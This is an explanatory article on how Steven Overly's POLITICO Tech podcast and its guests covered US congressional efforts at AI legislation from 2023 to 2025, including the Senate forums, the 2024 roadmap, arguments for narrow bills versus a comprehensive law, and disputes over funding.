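# Steven Overly's POLITICO Tech coverage of Congress and AI legislation

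## Who is Steven Overly, and what record did POLITICO Tech leave of Congress and AI?

Steven Overly is a journalist in Washington, D.C., who in 2023 became the host of POLITICO Tech, a podcast on technology and politics from the news organisation Politico. The show started about when Congress began to take up artificial intelligence seriously, and Overly followed that effort on air. He interviewed senators and House members who wanted to write AI law, critics of their work, and Politico colleagues who covered the Capitol. Four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held closed-door sessions with outside guests (the AI Insight Forums) and published recommendations (the Senate roadmap). A House task force wrote its own report. By 2025 much of the argument had moved to whether the federal government should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. At the end of that year,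 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single federal law covering most of the technology's risks and uses.

Overly came to the subject as a business reporter. By his own account, he started at The Washington Post and spent seven years there, covering first the region's technology and biotechnology companies, then federal technology policy, and later emerging technologies such as AI and driverless vehicles. On a 2015 fellowship at Columbia University, he studied corporate finance, accounting and economics for a year alongside MBA students. He joined Politico in May 2017, when Washington was opening a series of investigations into the tech industry after the 2016 election, and covered disputes over data privacy, disinformation, online speech and market competition. In early 2021 he switched to international trade. Roush (2023), in *Overly to host “Politico Tech” podcast*,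 announced his return to technology on August 1, 2023.

Overly's years covering trade influenced the show. Politico released 30 episodes between January 24 and March 10, 2025, and a large share covered tariffs, Chinese AI and Elon Musk's cuts to federal agencies. One, on February 24, was mainly about Congress's technology agenda. POLITICO Tech covered technology generally and returned to Congress when Congress acted, so it does not provide a continuous history of AI legislation.

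### The show and its host

In a typical episode, Overly interviews one guest. Episodes in that stretch of early 2025 ran from 11 to 23 minutes, and most in the second half of the year ran between 20 and 28. Overly says he and a senior producer are responsible for nearly every stage of an episode, including choosing the angle, booking guests and writing the script.

In April 2025 Politico made Overly editorial director of Politico Live, which stages the company's public events. According to the staff memo, which appears in Talking Biz News' *Politico taps Overly as editorial director of Politico Live*, he helped create the podcast and had hosted and produced all 381 episodes up to then. However, the producer Nirmal Mulaikal stood in as host on January 31, 2025. Some episodes were recorded live, at places including the British embassy in Washington, the CES technology fair in Las Vegas and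 the 2024 Democratic convention in Chicago. Politico recorded another live episode with Representative Jay Obernolte, a leader of the House AI task force, at its AI & Tech Summit in September 2024. According to the memo, Overly would keep hosting "for the time being" while he settled into the new job.

He was still hosting eight months later, though less often. The show came out nearly every weekday until early March 2025, then on Mondays and Thursdays, and by summer only on Thursdays. This slowdown came during the busiest period of the fight over state AI laws, so each week's developments had to share one short episode with the rest of technology policy or be held for a later one.

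The podcast's history after the December 18, 2025 episode, Politico's *What’s behind Trump’s new Tech Force*, is harder to establish. Roush (2026) reported in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* that on September 16, 2026, Politico started a technology-policy operation called Decoded, with nearly 50 journalists, a daily newsletter and a series of conferences. Roush mentions neither a podcast nor Overly. By October, however, the podcast's old feed was carrying Decoded. Pod Engine's *POLITICO Tech*, an entry in an independent podcast directory, lists new episodes dated October 15, 16 and 19, 2026, and now describes the programme as "The Decoded Podcast". The entry keeps the old title and still lists Overly as the host.

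That last detail deserves little weight because Pod Engine has no connection with Politico, nobody at Politico has claimed the entry, and a directory can easily carry an old host's name for months. A page from the New York public radio station WNYC is better evidence. The page, for the November 2026 segment *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms*, introduces Politico reporter Calder McHugh as "co-host" of the Decoded podcast. This implies a second host, who could be Overly or somebody else. The feed now carries Decoded and McHugh is one of its hosts, but Overly's role since December 2025 is unclear, and Politico's launch announcement, as Roush relays it, does not resolve this.

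Pod Engine's count of 1,053 episodes also overstates Overly's output, because it includes an earlier Politico programme that ran on the same feed. The first episode dates from March 2020, more than three years before he became host. The memo's figure of 381 is a better guide, with roughly one more episode a week for the rest of 2025.

### What Overly thinks, and what his guests think

Overly has said little in print about how Congress should handle AI. The main statement of his own views is an interview from October 1, 2025, *AI Literacy Series Ep. 13* (Vogel, 2025), which runs about 41 minutes. The interviewer, Miriam Vogel, runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. According to her summary, they discussed highlights from Politico's 2025 summit, how the technology landscape had changed since Overly first reported on it, and AI in government and the workforce. They also discussed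 how to bring nuance into conversations about AI and include more people in conversations about its effect on their lives.

These are topics, and the summary quotes nothing that Overly said about them. A reader can fairly infer that he cares about nuance and about who gets heard, which are a journalist's concerns more than a legislator's. Nothing in the summary puts him for or against a comprehensive law, or for or against federal limits on the states. (Vogel was herself a guest on POLITICO Tech four weeks later, to discuss her book on governing AI.)

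The opinions about legislation that people associate with the show therefore belong to the guests, who disagreed with one another. The show's framing falls somewhere between the guests' opinions and Overly's own. In a July 2025 episode title, Politico described President Trump's AI Action Plan as "a gift to Silicon Valley — with a catch". Overly had a say in angles and scripts, so some of that wording may well be his, but Politico publishes these texts without a byline, and it would be a mistake to quote them as his convictions.

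### What survives in writing

POLITICO Tech is an audio programme with a thin written record. Politico publishes a description of each episode, usually two to five sentences long, that gives the subject, the guest and sometimes the guest's main claim. Transcripts exist for a minority of episodes. Pod Engine has them for 370 of the 1,053 episodes and sells access to the full texts. The podcast app Metacast advertises one for Politico's *Sen. Todd Young delves into the new AI roadmap* (2024), an interview with the Indiana Republican who was one of the roadmap's four authors. These transcripts come from other companies, so a careful reader would check quotations against the audio.

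People outside Politico rarely wrote down what a guest said, but one case where somebody did shows how much an episode description can leave out. Overly first interviewed Young about AI in the summer of 2023. The episode's description, Politico's *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill* (2023), says that for Young the solution to worries about bias, national security and even "doomsday scenarios" lay outside Congress. Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023), the law firm's account of the same conversation for its clients, reports Young's point that existing laws "merely need to be applied to current and to future circumstances", and that the Senate would move to give federal agencies the staff and resources to apply them. That leaves Congress with a good deal to do, since it controls the agencies' budgets. The description is a reasonable summary of a 16-minute conversation, but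 someone who read only the description would think Young was more passive than he was.

No such check is available for other episodes. Politico's *Rep. Ted Lieu on what he wants to see from Congress* had only two sentences of published text. The second paraphrases one point that Lieu, a California Democrat with a background in computer science, made to Overly, which is that lawmakers don't need technical expertise to regulate AI. Lieu's reasons are in the audio. Episodes or their descriptions can also need correcting. Politico revised the December 11, 2025 episode on Trump's plan to override state AI laws because it had mischaracterised the position of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

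The guests fall into several groups, whose statements call for different kinds of caution. Members of Congress came from both parties and both chambers. Young appeared at least three times, most recently in June 2025, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn appeared together in November 2023. Members know the vote counts better than anyone, but a senator who predicts that a big bill will fail also helps decide whether it does. Former officials were freer to criticise. In May 2024, after Young's second interview, Politico interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who thought the roadmap too kind to the tech industry. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, spoke to Overly the week he left the administration. Guests also came from companies with money at stake. The head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz appeared in February 2025, when the firm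 wanted Washington to override the states.

In Politico's *The Senate's back*, Overly asked his colleagues Rebecca Kern and Brendan Bordelon whether the Senate's talk about AI would lead to any action. Bordelon returned in 2025 to discuss the fight over state laws. These conversations are the closest the show came to explaining Congress from the outside, because the reporters were not promoting a bill. But they were still judging events as they unfolded, often within days of the news.

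Chuck Schumer, the person most closely identified with the Senate's effort, may never have been a guest. Around the release of the roadmap, Politico ran an episode titled "Chuck Schumer just fired the Senate’s AI starting gun", but the title doesn't establish that Overly interviewed him. The descriptions from January to early March 2025 and from mid-June to December of that year don't list him as a guest, though he may have appeared at another time. In the interviews whose guests are known, Young speaks for Schumer's group more often than any other member, and he was a Republican who had doubts about sweeping legislation from the start.

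### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

Much of what the guests argued about depends on a few rules of Congress. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to a committee responsible for its subject. The committee may hold hearings, where members question witnesses in public, and may then amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president to sign. A bill that has not passed both by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its sponsors have to start again.

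Congress can hold a hearing without a bill. On September 12, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI legislation. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the senators mostly discussed an outline that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had released four days earlier. Blumenthal hoped to turn the outline into legislation by the end of that year. Congress produced many outlines, frameworks and roadmaps on AI, which have no legal force.

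The chief obstacle in the Senate is that a senator can hold up most bills by refusing to let debate end, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 senators. The House passes bills by simple majority. The Democrats and their allies held 51 Senate seats in 2023 and 2024, and the Republicans held 53 from 2025, so an ordinary AI bill needed votes from both parties. Senator Martin Heinrich, another member of Schumer's group, said in The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence* that the Senate would have to "get something with 60 votes across the finish line". He didn't think that looking to the European Union, with its different regulatory tradition, was usually the way to do it.

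The Senate can get around the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that limits debate and allows passage by simple majority. Its rules let senators strike out provisions that have no effect, or only an incidental one, on federal spending or revenue. A tax credit for data centres would easily qualify, but a rule that AI companies must test their models for safety would qualify only if its supporters could tie it convincingly to spending or revenue. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws tried to pass it through reconciliation.

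That ban was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution already gives federal law priority where the two conflict, and Congress can go further and forbid the states to regulate a field. It can replace the state rules with a national standard or remove them without a replacement. People who favour "preemption" may mean either, and the two have very different consequences for anyone a state law protects.

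The last distinction is between a comprehensive law and a narrow bill, which addresses a single problem such as AI-made fake videos in elections. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline proposed a comprehensive law. It would have required companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with an independent oversight body. Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told The New Republic that the American approach would probably be more specific than Europe's and in some sense give better guidance, but would come more slowly and unevenly because the country was not passing one law to cover everything.

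A narrow bill has fewer opponents to win over, but it can still fail. Blumenthal and Blackburn came on POLITICO Tech in 2023 to talk about their Kids Online Safety Act, which dealt with harm to children on social media and similar services. The Senate passed it, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

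## Why did lawmakers doubt in 2023 that one big AI law would pass?

In the speech that launched his effort to write a comprehensive AI law, Chuck Schumer warned that "success is not guaranteed" and that one law might not be able to tackle every issue. He was speaking on June 21, 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where he also promised to "work very hard to come up with comprehensive legislation". The prepared text, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, has a list of principles and a plan for meetings but no draft bill. Schumer put innovation first, followed by security, accountability, the protection of democratic "foundations", and explainability. By explainability he meant that a company should be able to tell users in simple terms why its system gave a particular answer, which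 he conceded even the experts often couldn't do.

Senate leaders usually let individual senators or committees write bills, as Jalonick (2023) noted in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. Schumer instead led the work himself, with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The House had no matching effort, and its Republican leaders had set no ambitious goals on AI, so it was unclear how even a Senate bill with 60 votes would pass the House.

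### Forums in place of hearings

Schumer complained that in hearings each member asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. Young later explained the problem more fully to an audience of investors and company founders, in a conversation whose transcript was published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He said that under the traditional process, several committees would each have held public hearings of two or three hours, and members would rarely have explored the subject in depth. The working group instead held three briefings and then nine AI Insight Forums, where senators sat around long tables and listened to guests without cameras present. The notes and recommendations were then supposed to go to the committees, which would hold hearings and write bills as usual.

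The forums ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023, and heard 165 guests, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*. Subjects included innovation, work, elections, privacy and liability, copyright, "doomsday scenarios" and national security. The first forum drew the most attention because its guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Each of nearly two dozen participants had three minutes to speak, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Schumer said everybody raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, but they disagreed about what that role should be. Several companies favoured licences for AI systems, for example, while IBM's chief executive told the same meeting that he opposed them.

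Some senators objected to holding the meeting behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and said the executives should not be advising Congress out of public view. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies, said the people in the room had a combined net worth of $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Civil rights and labour groups did attend, as did Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic bias, who said she had tried to draw attention to harms already occurring.

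Young told the Indiana radio station 95.3 MNC (2023) that people had said things they might not have said in public. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators asked well-informed questions and that nobody was performing for television. He also thought the guest list had improved by the end. As a guest, Capps had some reason to think well of the event, but his account is specific. He counted about 80 congressional staff members taking notes.

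The forums may well have taught senators a good deal, but they were a poor guide to whether a bill could pass, because nobody in the room had to vote. MeriTalk's *Senate AI Lead Hails Bipartisan Effort Ahead of Forum on IP, Copyright* reported that Young was surprised by how little the senators had disagreed, but thought their consensus might break down once bills went to committee and "the television cameras are turned on". He named labour as a likely point of conflict.

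### Competing bills

Other members released their own plans before the forums had finished. The most ambitious was the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, whose oversight body could audit certain AI systems for harms before granting a licence. According to *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (Lenhart, 2023), the outline also mentioned a right to human review of critical decisions and "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had a separate bill to create a commission that would oversee digital companies on competition and other issues. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had a much smaller bill that would require disclaimers on election ads with deceptive AI-generated images or sound.

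These members disagreed about how much to regulate and about who should issue licences under a licensing system. Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) recounts that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing agencies already had the competence to regulate AI. Schumer called whether to create a new agency one of the biggest questions Congress had to answer. A comprehensive law would have had to settle that question, while Klobuchar's bill did not need to.

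POLITICO Tech covered the subject as Congress returned from its summer break. The podcast directory Podm8 dates Overly's conversation with Rebecca Kern and Brendan Bordelon about the Senate's agenda to September 5, 2023, and a companion episode on the House to September 11. On the day of the first forum, the podcast covered what Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted from Schumer. Politico's description of the Senate episode does not indicate whether the two reporters expected the Senate to act.

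### Young: apply the laws that exist

Young was one of the four senators in charge of the effort, but he had already told Overly on August 3, six weeks after Schumer's speech, that he expected agencies to be better equipped and did not expect a sweeping law.

Young gave clearer reasons on September 20, when he argued that the law already forbids "most of the things that people are concerned about", in remarks that appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Exploring the Future of AI Legislation*. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a person or a program makes the decision. On this view, Congress should mostly regulate conduct rather than technology, and agencies should hire people who understand AI well enough to enforce the rules. At the Andreessen Horowitz event, Young also said he wanted permanent AI expertise in the White House and more spending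 on AI for national security. He called the probability of an AI catastrophe "low, but not non-existent" and wanted the government to study such dangers before imposing costly limits.

The word "most" is the weak point in Young's argument. Existing law helps when someone is harmed in a way a statute already covers, but it doesn't require companies to test models before release, which is the sort of duty Hawley and Blumenthal had in mind. Young did allow for exceptions where there was a compelling argument. He was also speaking both times to business audiences, who had reason to like what they heard.

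### Lieu and Buck: ask a commission first

Ted Lieu's interview followed on September 7. His opinion article *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* suggests why he thought lawmakers could regulate AI without technical expertise. In it, he cited the Food and Drug Administration, which Congress created to regulate medicines, as a precedent for an AI agency. Members of Congress can decide that drugs must be safe and leave the chemistry to an agency's scientists, and they could divide the work on AI in the same way.

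But Lieu thought a bill to create such an agency right away "would not pass Congress". He proposed starting with a nonpartisan commission that would recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should regulate and what standards it should apply. He wrote that a self-driving car that can exceed 100 miles per hour would need rules but a smart toaster might not. Lieu introduced the commission bill in June 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. He hoped to fill the commission with people who knew the technology or civil rights law, according to Brookings' *California Congressman Ted Lieu talks about the state of AI governance*. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a Senate version.

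Buck came on the show in the second half of 2023 mainly to talk about his effort to curb the market power of Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. In 2021 he and the Democrat David Cicilline had got a series of bills to do this through the House Judiciary Committee, but the most important ones died in the full House. Buck told Overly that after Republicans won the chamber, their leaders had no intention of reviving the bills. Politico wrote up the interview as *House push to break up Silicon Valley giants is over, for now*. "I want to be a champion, but I have to be realistic," Buck said, and he had turned to issues where he could find support in both parties, including AI.

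Congress can easily agree on a commission because it postpones the hard choices. Buck anticipated this criticism and denied that he was putting off more serious action. He argued that members were busy with urgent business and partisan fights over investigations into Donald Trump and Hunter Biden, and that a commission would have the time and focus they lacked. His experience with the antitrust bills gives his argument some support, since they had sponsors from both parties and committee approval and still failed. Yet the same leaders could ignore a commission's report, and the commission bill never reached a vote. Lieu later helped lead the House AI task force, which was made up of members of Congress.

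### Warner: start small, but start

The best documented of these conversations is Overly's September 28 interview with Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. The episode description, Politico's *Sen. Mark Warner’s big AI idea is to think small*, sums up his advice as "Be less ambitious". An accompanying article, Politico's *Warner on AI regulation*, quotes him at length and explains his reasoning.

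Warner did not want Congress to repeat with AI what it had done with social media. It had let the companies grow first, intending to work out the rules later, and after years of hearings its record was "a big fat zippo". He also thought that trying to deal with every AI risk in a single law could produce nothing: "if we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs".

His solution was to focus on the two areas where he thought AI could do enormous damage soonest, elections and financial markets. In both, he worried about deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. A fake recording of a candidate could spread in the last days of a campaign, and a fake statement by a chief executive could move a share price before anyone corrected it. He named the same two areas that autumn at Georgetown University, where he spoke of the risk of "large-scale massive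 undermining", as the student newspaper The Hoya reported.

Warner was less sure what the law should require. He was considering labels for deepfakes and perhaps rules about bias, though he had reservations about letting companies apply the labels. He was also weighing higher penalties under existing laws for people who used AI to undermine elections or markets.

Penalties raise the question of who is liable. Section 230, a law from the early days of the internet, largely shields companies from liability for what their users post. If a user uploads a defamatory video, the victim can generally sue the user but not the platform. An AI company's position is different when its own system produced the video. Warner said even the law's biggest advocates had told him they did not expect its protection to extend to AI. If he was right, Section 230 was less of an obstacle to AI legislation than it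 seemed. But he was relaying private conversations, and even if Section 230 doesn't cover AI, Congress still has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the developer and how much to the user.

Warner was not opposed in principle to a new federal agency, but he didn't think a Republican House would create one and said he "wouldn't put all my eggs in that basket". He admitted that a targeted bill would have trouble passing too, especially if it dealt with election security.

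Warner cited as a warning the RESTRICT Act, which he had introduced earlier in 2023 with John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican. It would have given the Commerce Department more oversight of foreign-owned technology firms, the best-known target being the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Warner said he had White House support and had been "lining up senators two by two, like Noah's Ark", before political attacks stalled the bill. He inferred that if the parties could not agree on Chinese technology, which both saw as a threat, they were unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a bill can also lose support over how it is drafted, and the RESTRICT Act's powers were broad.

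### How Young and Warner differed

Young and Warner made the same forecast for different reasons. Warner doubted that Congress could pass a big bill, and most of his objections would have gone away with 60 reliable votes in the Senate and a friendly House. Young would have had doubts even with those votes, because he thought that existing law already covered most of the issues and that Congress could damage a leading American industry by hurrying.

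Warner and Young also drew opposite lessons from social media. Warner saw it as the reason to act quickly, and he wanted rules with "the force of law" soon, even at the risk that industry would treat a first small bill as the last. Young favoured "sort of a wait-and-see approach". He thought some colleagues were bringing an old fight into the AI debate, and he complained about members who saw AI as a chance to pass bills they had prepared two decades earlier.

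R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, quoted Warner's "goose eggs" remark in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) to support breaking AI policy into smaller parts. But it also argued against a federal AI department and for relying first on existing regulation, which is much closer to Young's position than to Warner's. The two senators did share a concern about elections. On October 3 Young singled out the 2024 campaign as a major concern and said lawmakers agreed that Congress had to act, according to The Washington Times (2023).

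Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology and campaigned for years against the business models of social media companies. They told Overly on September 18 that Washington would have to speed up if it hoped to keep AI's risks in check, according to Politico's *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'* (2023). The need for speed doesn't by itself favour a comprehensive law, since a narrow bill is usually quicker to write and pass. Warner could have agreed with them about the urgency, but he would face trouble later if companies kept releasing stronger systems while Congress dealt with one misuse at a time.

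### What became of narrow-first

Congress did not pass a law on either of Warner's first two targets before the 2024 election. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved bills to require disclaimers on AI-made political ads and to ban deceptive AI-made depictions of federal candidates. Republican opponents saw the bills as a threat to political speech, and neither became law. Warner and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill on AI threats to the financial system in December 2023, but it expired when that Congress ended.

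The narrow AI bill that did pass addressed a different problem, intimate images published without consent. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, nearly 20 months after Warner's interview. It makes publishing such images a crime, including those made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it without opposition and the House by 409 votes to 2. Warner had been troubled by the question of who should answer for abuse. The act holds the people who publish the images and the platforms responsible, so Congress did not have to decide what the AI system's developer owed anyone.

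Congress's later action on TikTok also gives Warner some support. In April 2024 it passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores. The law was much narrower than Warner's RESTRICT Act, though it also helped that the law was packaged with military aid to Ukraine and Israel, which many members were determined to pass.

Warner was right that a small bill could succeed while a comprehensive one was going nowhere, but being narrow was not enough. He had chosen his targets by how much damage AI could do and how soon. Rules on election deepfakes limit what people may say about candidates, and each party has to wonder which side they will hurt. But hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend publishing fake nude pictures of real people. Neither chamber voted on a comprehensive AI bill in 2023 or 2024, so the comparison is limited because we don't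 know how many votes one would have received.

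## What did Overly's guests make of the Senate's 2024 roadmap?

On May 15, 2024, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published the Senate roadmap, 31 pages of recommendations that grew out of the AI Insight Forums. Five weeks earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued on POLITICO Tech for a big, stringent AI bill. Schumer was no longer promising one by early May, when he told a conference, "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan," as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024). Committees would write separate bills, and the Senate would take them up as they became ready.

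### What the four senators asked for

The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made their firmest request about money. They wanted the government to start spending "at least $32 billion per year" on AI innovation outside defence as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2021 the commission proposed doubling federal AI spending each year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, but Congress had so far ignored the proposal, according to The Washington Times (2024). Indiana Public Media gave the earlier steps as $8 billion in fiscal 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. Fiscal 2024 was already more than half over, and the senators asked for emergency spending to close the gap. They did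 not say how much more defence projects would cost.

The senators were definite about only a few pieces of legislation. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and wanted committees to write bills on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, training for workers and standards for AI in critical infrastructure. Their wording was weaker on transparency rules, imitations of people's faces and voices, children's safety online and a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour. They asked committees to "consider" legislation on these subjects, or to consider whether any was needed.

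The senators left the hardest questions open. Committees were to decide which systems to regulate and whether the law needed new standards for holding developers, the businesses that use their systems, or individual users liable for harm. Some forum guests had proposed choosing which systems to regulate by the computing power that goes into a model, others by what people use it for. The senators preferred to look at what a system can do, but did not say when a developer should have to test a model before releasing it. They wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to restrict exports of powerful AI systems. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and to judge how likely it was. They made no recommendation on whether to create a new agency.

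The roadmap had no legislative text setting out who must do what, and usually what happens if they don't, as a bill would. The committee chairs were free to ignore it. The existing bills that the senators endorsed still had to pass both chambers. One was Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, which would establish a National AI Research Resource to give researchers and students computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

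Returning the work to the committees made some political sense. In *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, recorded outside Overly's show, the R Street Institute analyst told Pethokoukis that the forums had seemed to take authority away from committee members, who did not like it.

### Babin and Young on what would come next

Overly's guest on the morning of the roadmap's release was Reggie Babin, a lobbyist at the law firm Akin who had been Schumer's chief counsel until 2022. The episode description for POLITICO's *Chuck Schumer just fired the Senate’s AI starting gun* includes the statement that people expected "a flurry of legislative action", but does not make clear whether Babin did.

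One sentence from Babin's appearance on the show survives in writing, in Akin's *Reggie Babin Discusses AI Roadmap with POLITICO Tech and Washington Post* (2024). He told Overly that the most important thing was that committees now had "clarity in terms of what the majority leader thinks is important". This is a practical reason to take a non-binding report seriously, because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor. A committee chair who wants a vote therefore has good reason to write a bill the leader wants. But Schumer's priorities carried this weight only while he was majority leader. Republicans won the Senate that November, so the committees had less than eight months, including an election, to act on the roadmap under him.

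Babin also told The Washington Post that the aim had been to satisfy the 80 percent of stakeholders "in the middle of this conversation", and that the working group had done so. He had worked for Schumer, and his firm advised companies on AI legislation, so he was not a neutral judge of which views were in the middle.

Young came on two days later for 16 minutes. Politico's introduction called the roadmap's release "about as close to bipartisanship as Washington gets these days" and asked whether it could last. His answer to Overly is in the audio, but he was optimistic elsewhere. At the launch he predicted that House colleagues would receive the roadmap well. On July 10 he told Schneider (2024), in *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, that AI had "not grown particularly partisan" in Congress. The Republican platform had just promised to repeal President Biden's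 executive order on AI. Young dismissed this, joking that 22-year-old interns sometimes write such documents, and expected "mostly continuity" from one administration to the next. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

### Venkatasubramanian's objections

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer science professor at Brown University, had advised the senators at the second forum in October 2023. He also helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of protections people should have from automated systems. On May 20, he told Overly that the roadmap "does feel like a disappointment". According to the episode description on Pod Engine, he thought it was too favourable to the tech industry and said it failed to address risks such as bias and deception.

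His reasoning is clearer in his writing outside the show. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Venkatasubramanian (2023) asked Congress to ensure that AI systems are tested for safety and do not discriminate. He wanted companies to show their work to an independent authority instead of evaluating themselves. He also argued that such rules would help innovation. People at many companies had told him that a careful firm gains nothing if its competitors are careless, and that uncertainty about future rules was a reason to wait. He thought rules binding on everyone would address both problems. He compared them to lane markings, recalling that drivers in the town where he grew up treated lanes as suggestions, which slowed traffic.

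Venkatasubramanian had also asked for the CREATE AI Act, and the senators endorsed it. They did much less on testing, encouraging companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of "industry standards". This left the industry to set the standard and check its own work.

He gave a fuller assessment the day after the release, in a statement included in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). He said the roadmap contained "deep giveaways for defense projects" and "superficial lip service" to civil rights and accountability, and he complained that the senators had not built on the executive branch's work. He found it telling that the groups celebrating the roadmap had always opposed governing AI.

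The roadmap's text supports Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, better on bias than on deception. He counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. The third is in a sentence acknowledging that "some have concerns" about bias. The senators proposed more on deception, including protections against fraud and technical labels showing where a video or image came from, but they mostly just asked committees to consider or explore these ideas.

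Many civil society groups shared his disappointment. The directors of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic". On the day of his interview, AI Now and other groups released a "shadow report" in which they described the roadmap as merely a commitment to spend public money on innovation, with no explanation of how it would protect people, as Axios (2024) reported. Some critics were more hopeful. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the real test was whether the four senators would now help pass the parts that protect people.

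### The case for restraint

People who welcomed the roadmap often described it much as Venkatasubramanian did. Thierer was pleased that it had no general licensing system for AI, no new federal computer commission and no sweeping liability rules. He told Pethokoukis that some people had wanted Schumer to "go for broke" on regulation, and "thank God" Schumer had let them down. He thought heavy regulation would help China and other rivals catch up, and that delaying regulation would give the technology time to prove itself. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the roadmap "empty of much actual content" but said it could have been much worse.

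The Biden administration, like industry, was emphasising the benefits of AI. The day before the roadmap's release, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office where Venkatasubramanian had worked, came on POLITICO Tech to discuss Biden's shift towards what AI could do for people.

Young's position was more moderate than Thierer's. He still wanted to rely mainly on existing law, as he had told Overly in 2023, but he told Schneider that committees should write fixes where it fell short. The roadmap takes much the same position, but adds that regulators might need access to information about opaque systems and that some high-risk uses might call for specific requirements.

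Six weeks after the roadmap came out, the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The ruling made it harder to rely on existing law for AI, because that requires agencies to apply old statutes to new technology. Young supported the ruling, but he admitted to Schneider that Congress could no longer pass vague laws and leave administrations to work out the rest. "It's our time to put up or shut up," he said. Venkatasubramanian had complained that the senators did not supply the details, which mattered more after the ruling. Thierer had less reason to worry, since he thought Congress was too dysfunctional to pass even its bad ideas.

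### Following the money

The roadmap's proposal to spend billions had wider support in Washington than any other part of it. Thierer joked that "seemingly everybody" in the debate agreed the government should spend more, but he disagreed and called the proposal "high-tech pork". AI Now's directors objected for a different reason. They feared that the money would strengthen the companies that already dominated AI infrastructure.

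Overly had covered the problem on May 13, two days before the release, with Sethuraman Panchanathan as his guest. Panchanathan was director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had promised the NSF $81 billion over five years, but Congress had not provided the money. According to the episode description on Pod Engine, Panchanathan was lobbying lawmakers while "cobbling together" funds for AI research from a shrinking budget and private companies.

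Congress can break a promise like this because it approves spending in two steps. One law authorises an amount, which works as a ceiling or a target, and a separate appropriations law provides the money. For fiscal 2024, Congress authorised more than $15 billion for the NSF but appropriated about $9 billion, less than the year before. The four senators asked Congress to fund these underfunded accounts as part of the $32 billion, so they were partly asking for money it had already promised.

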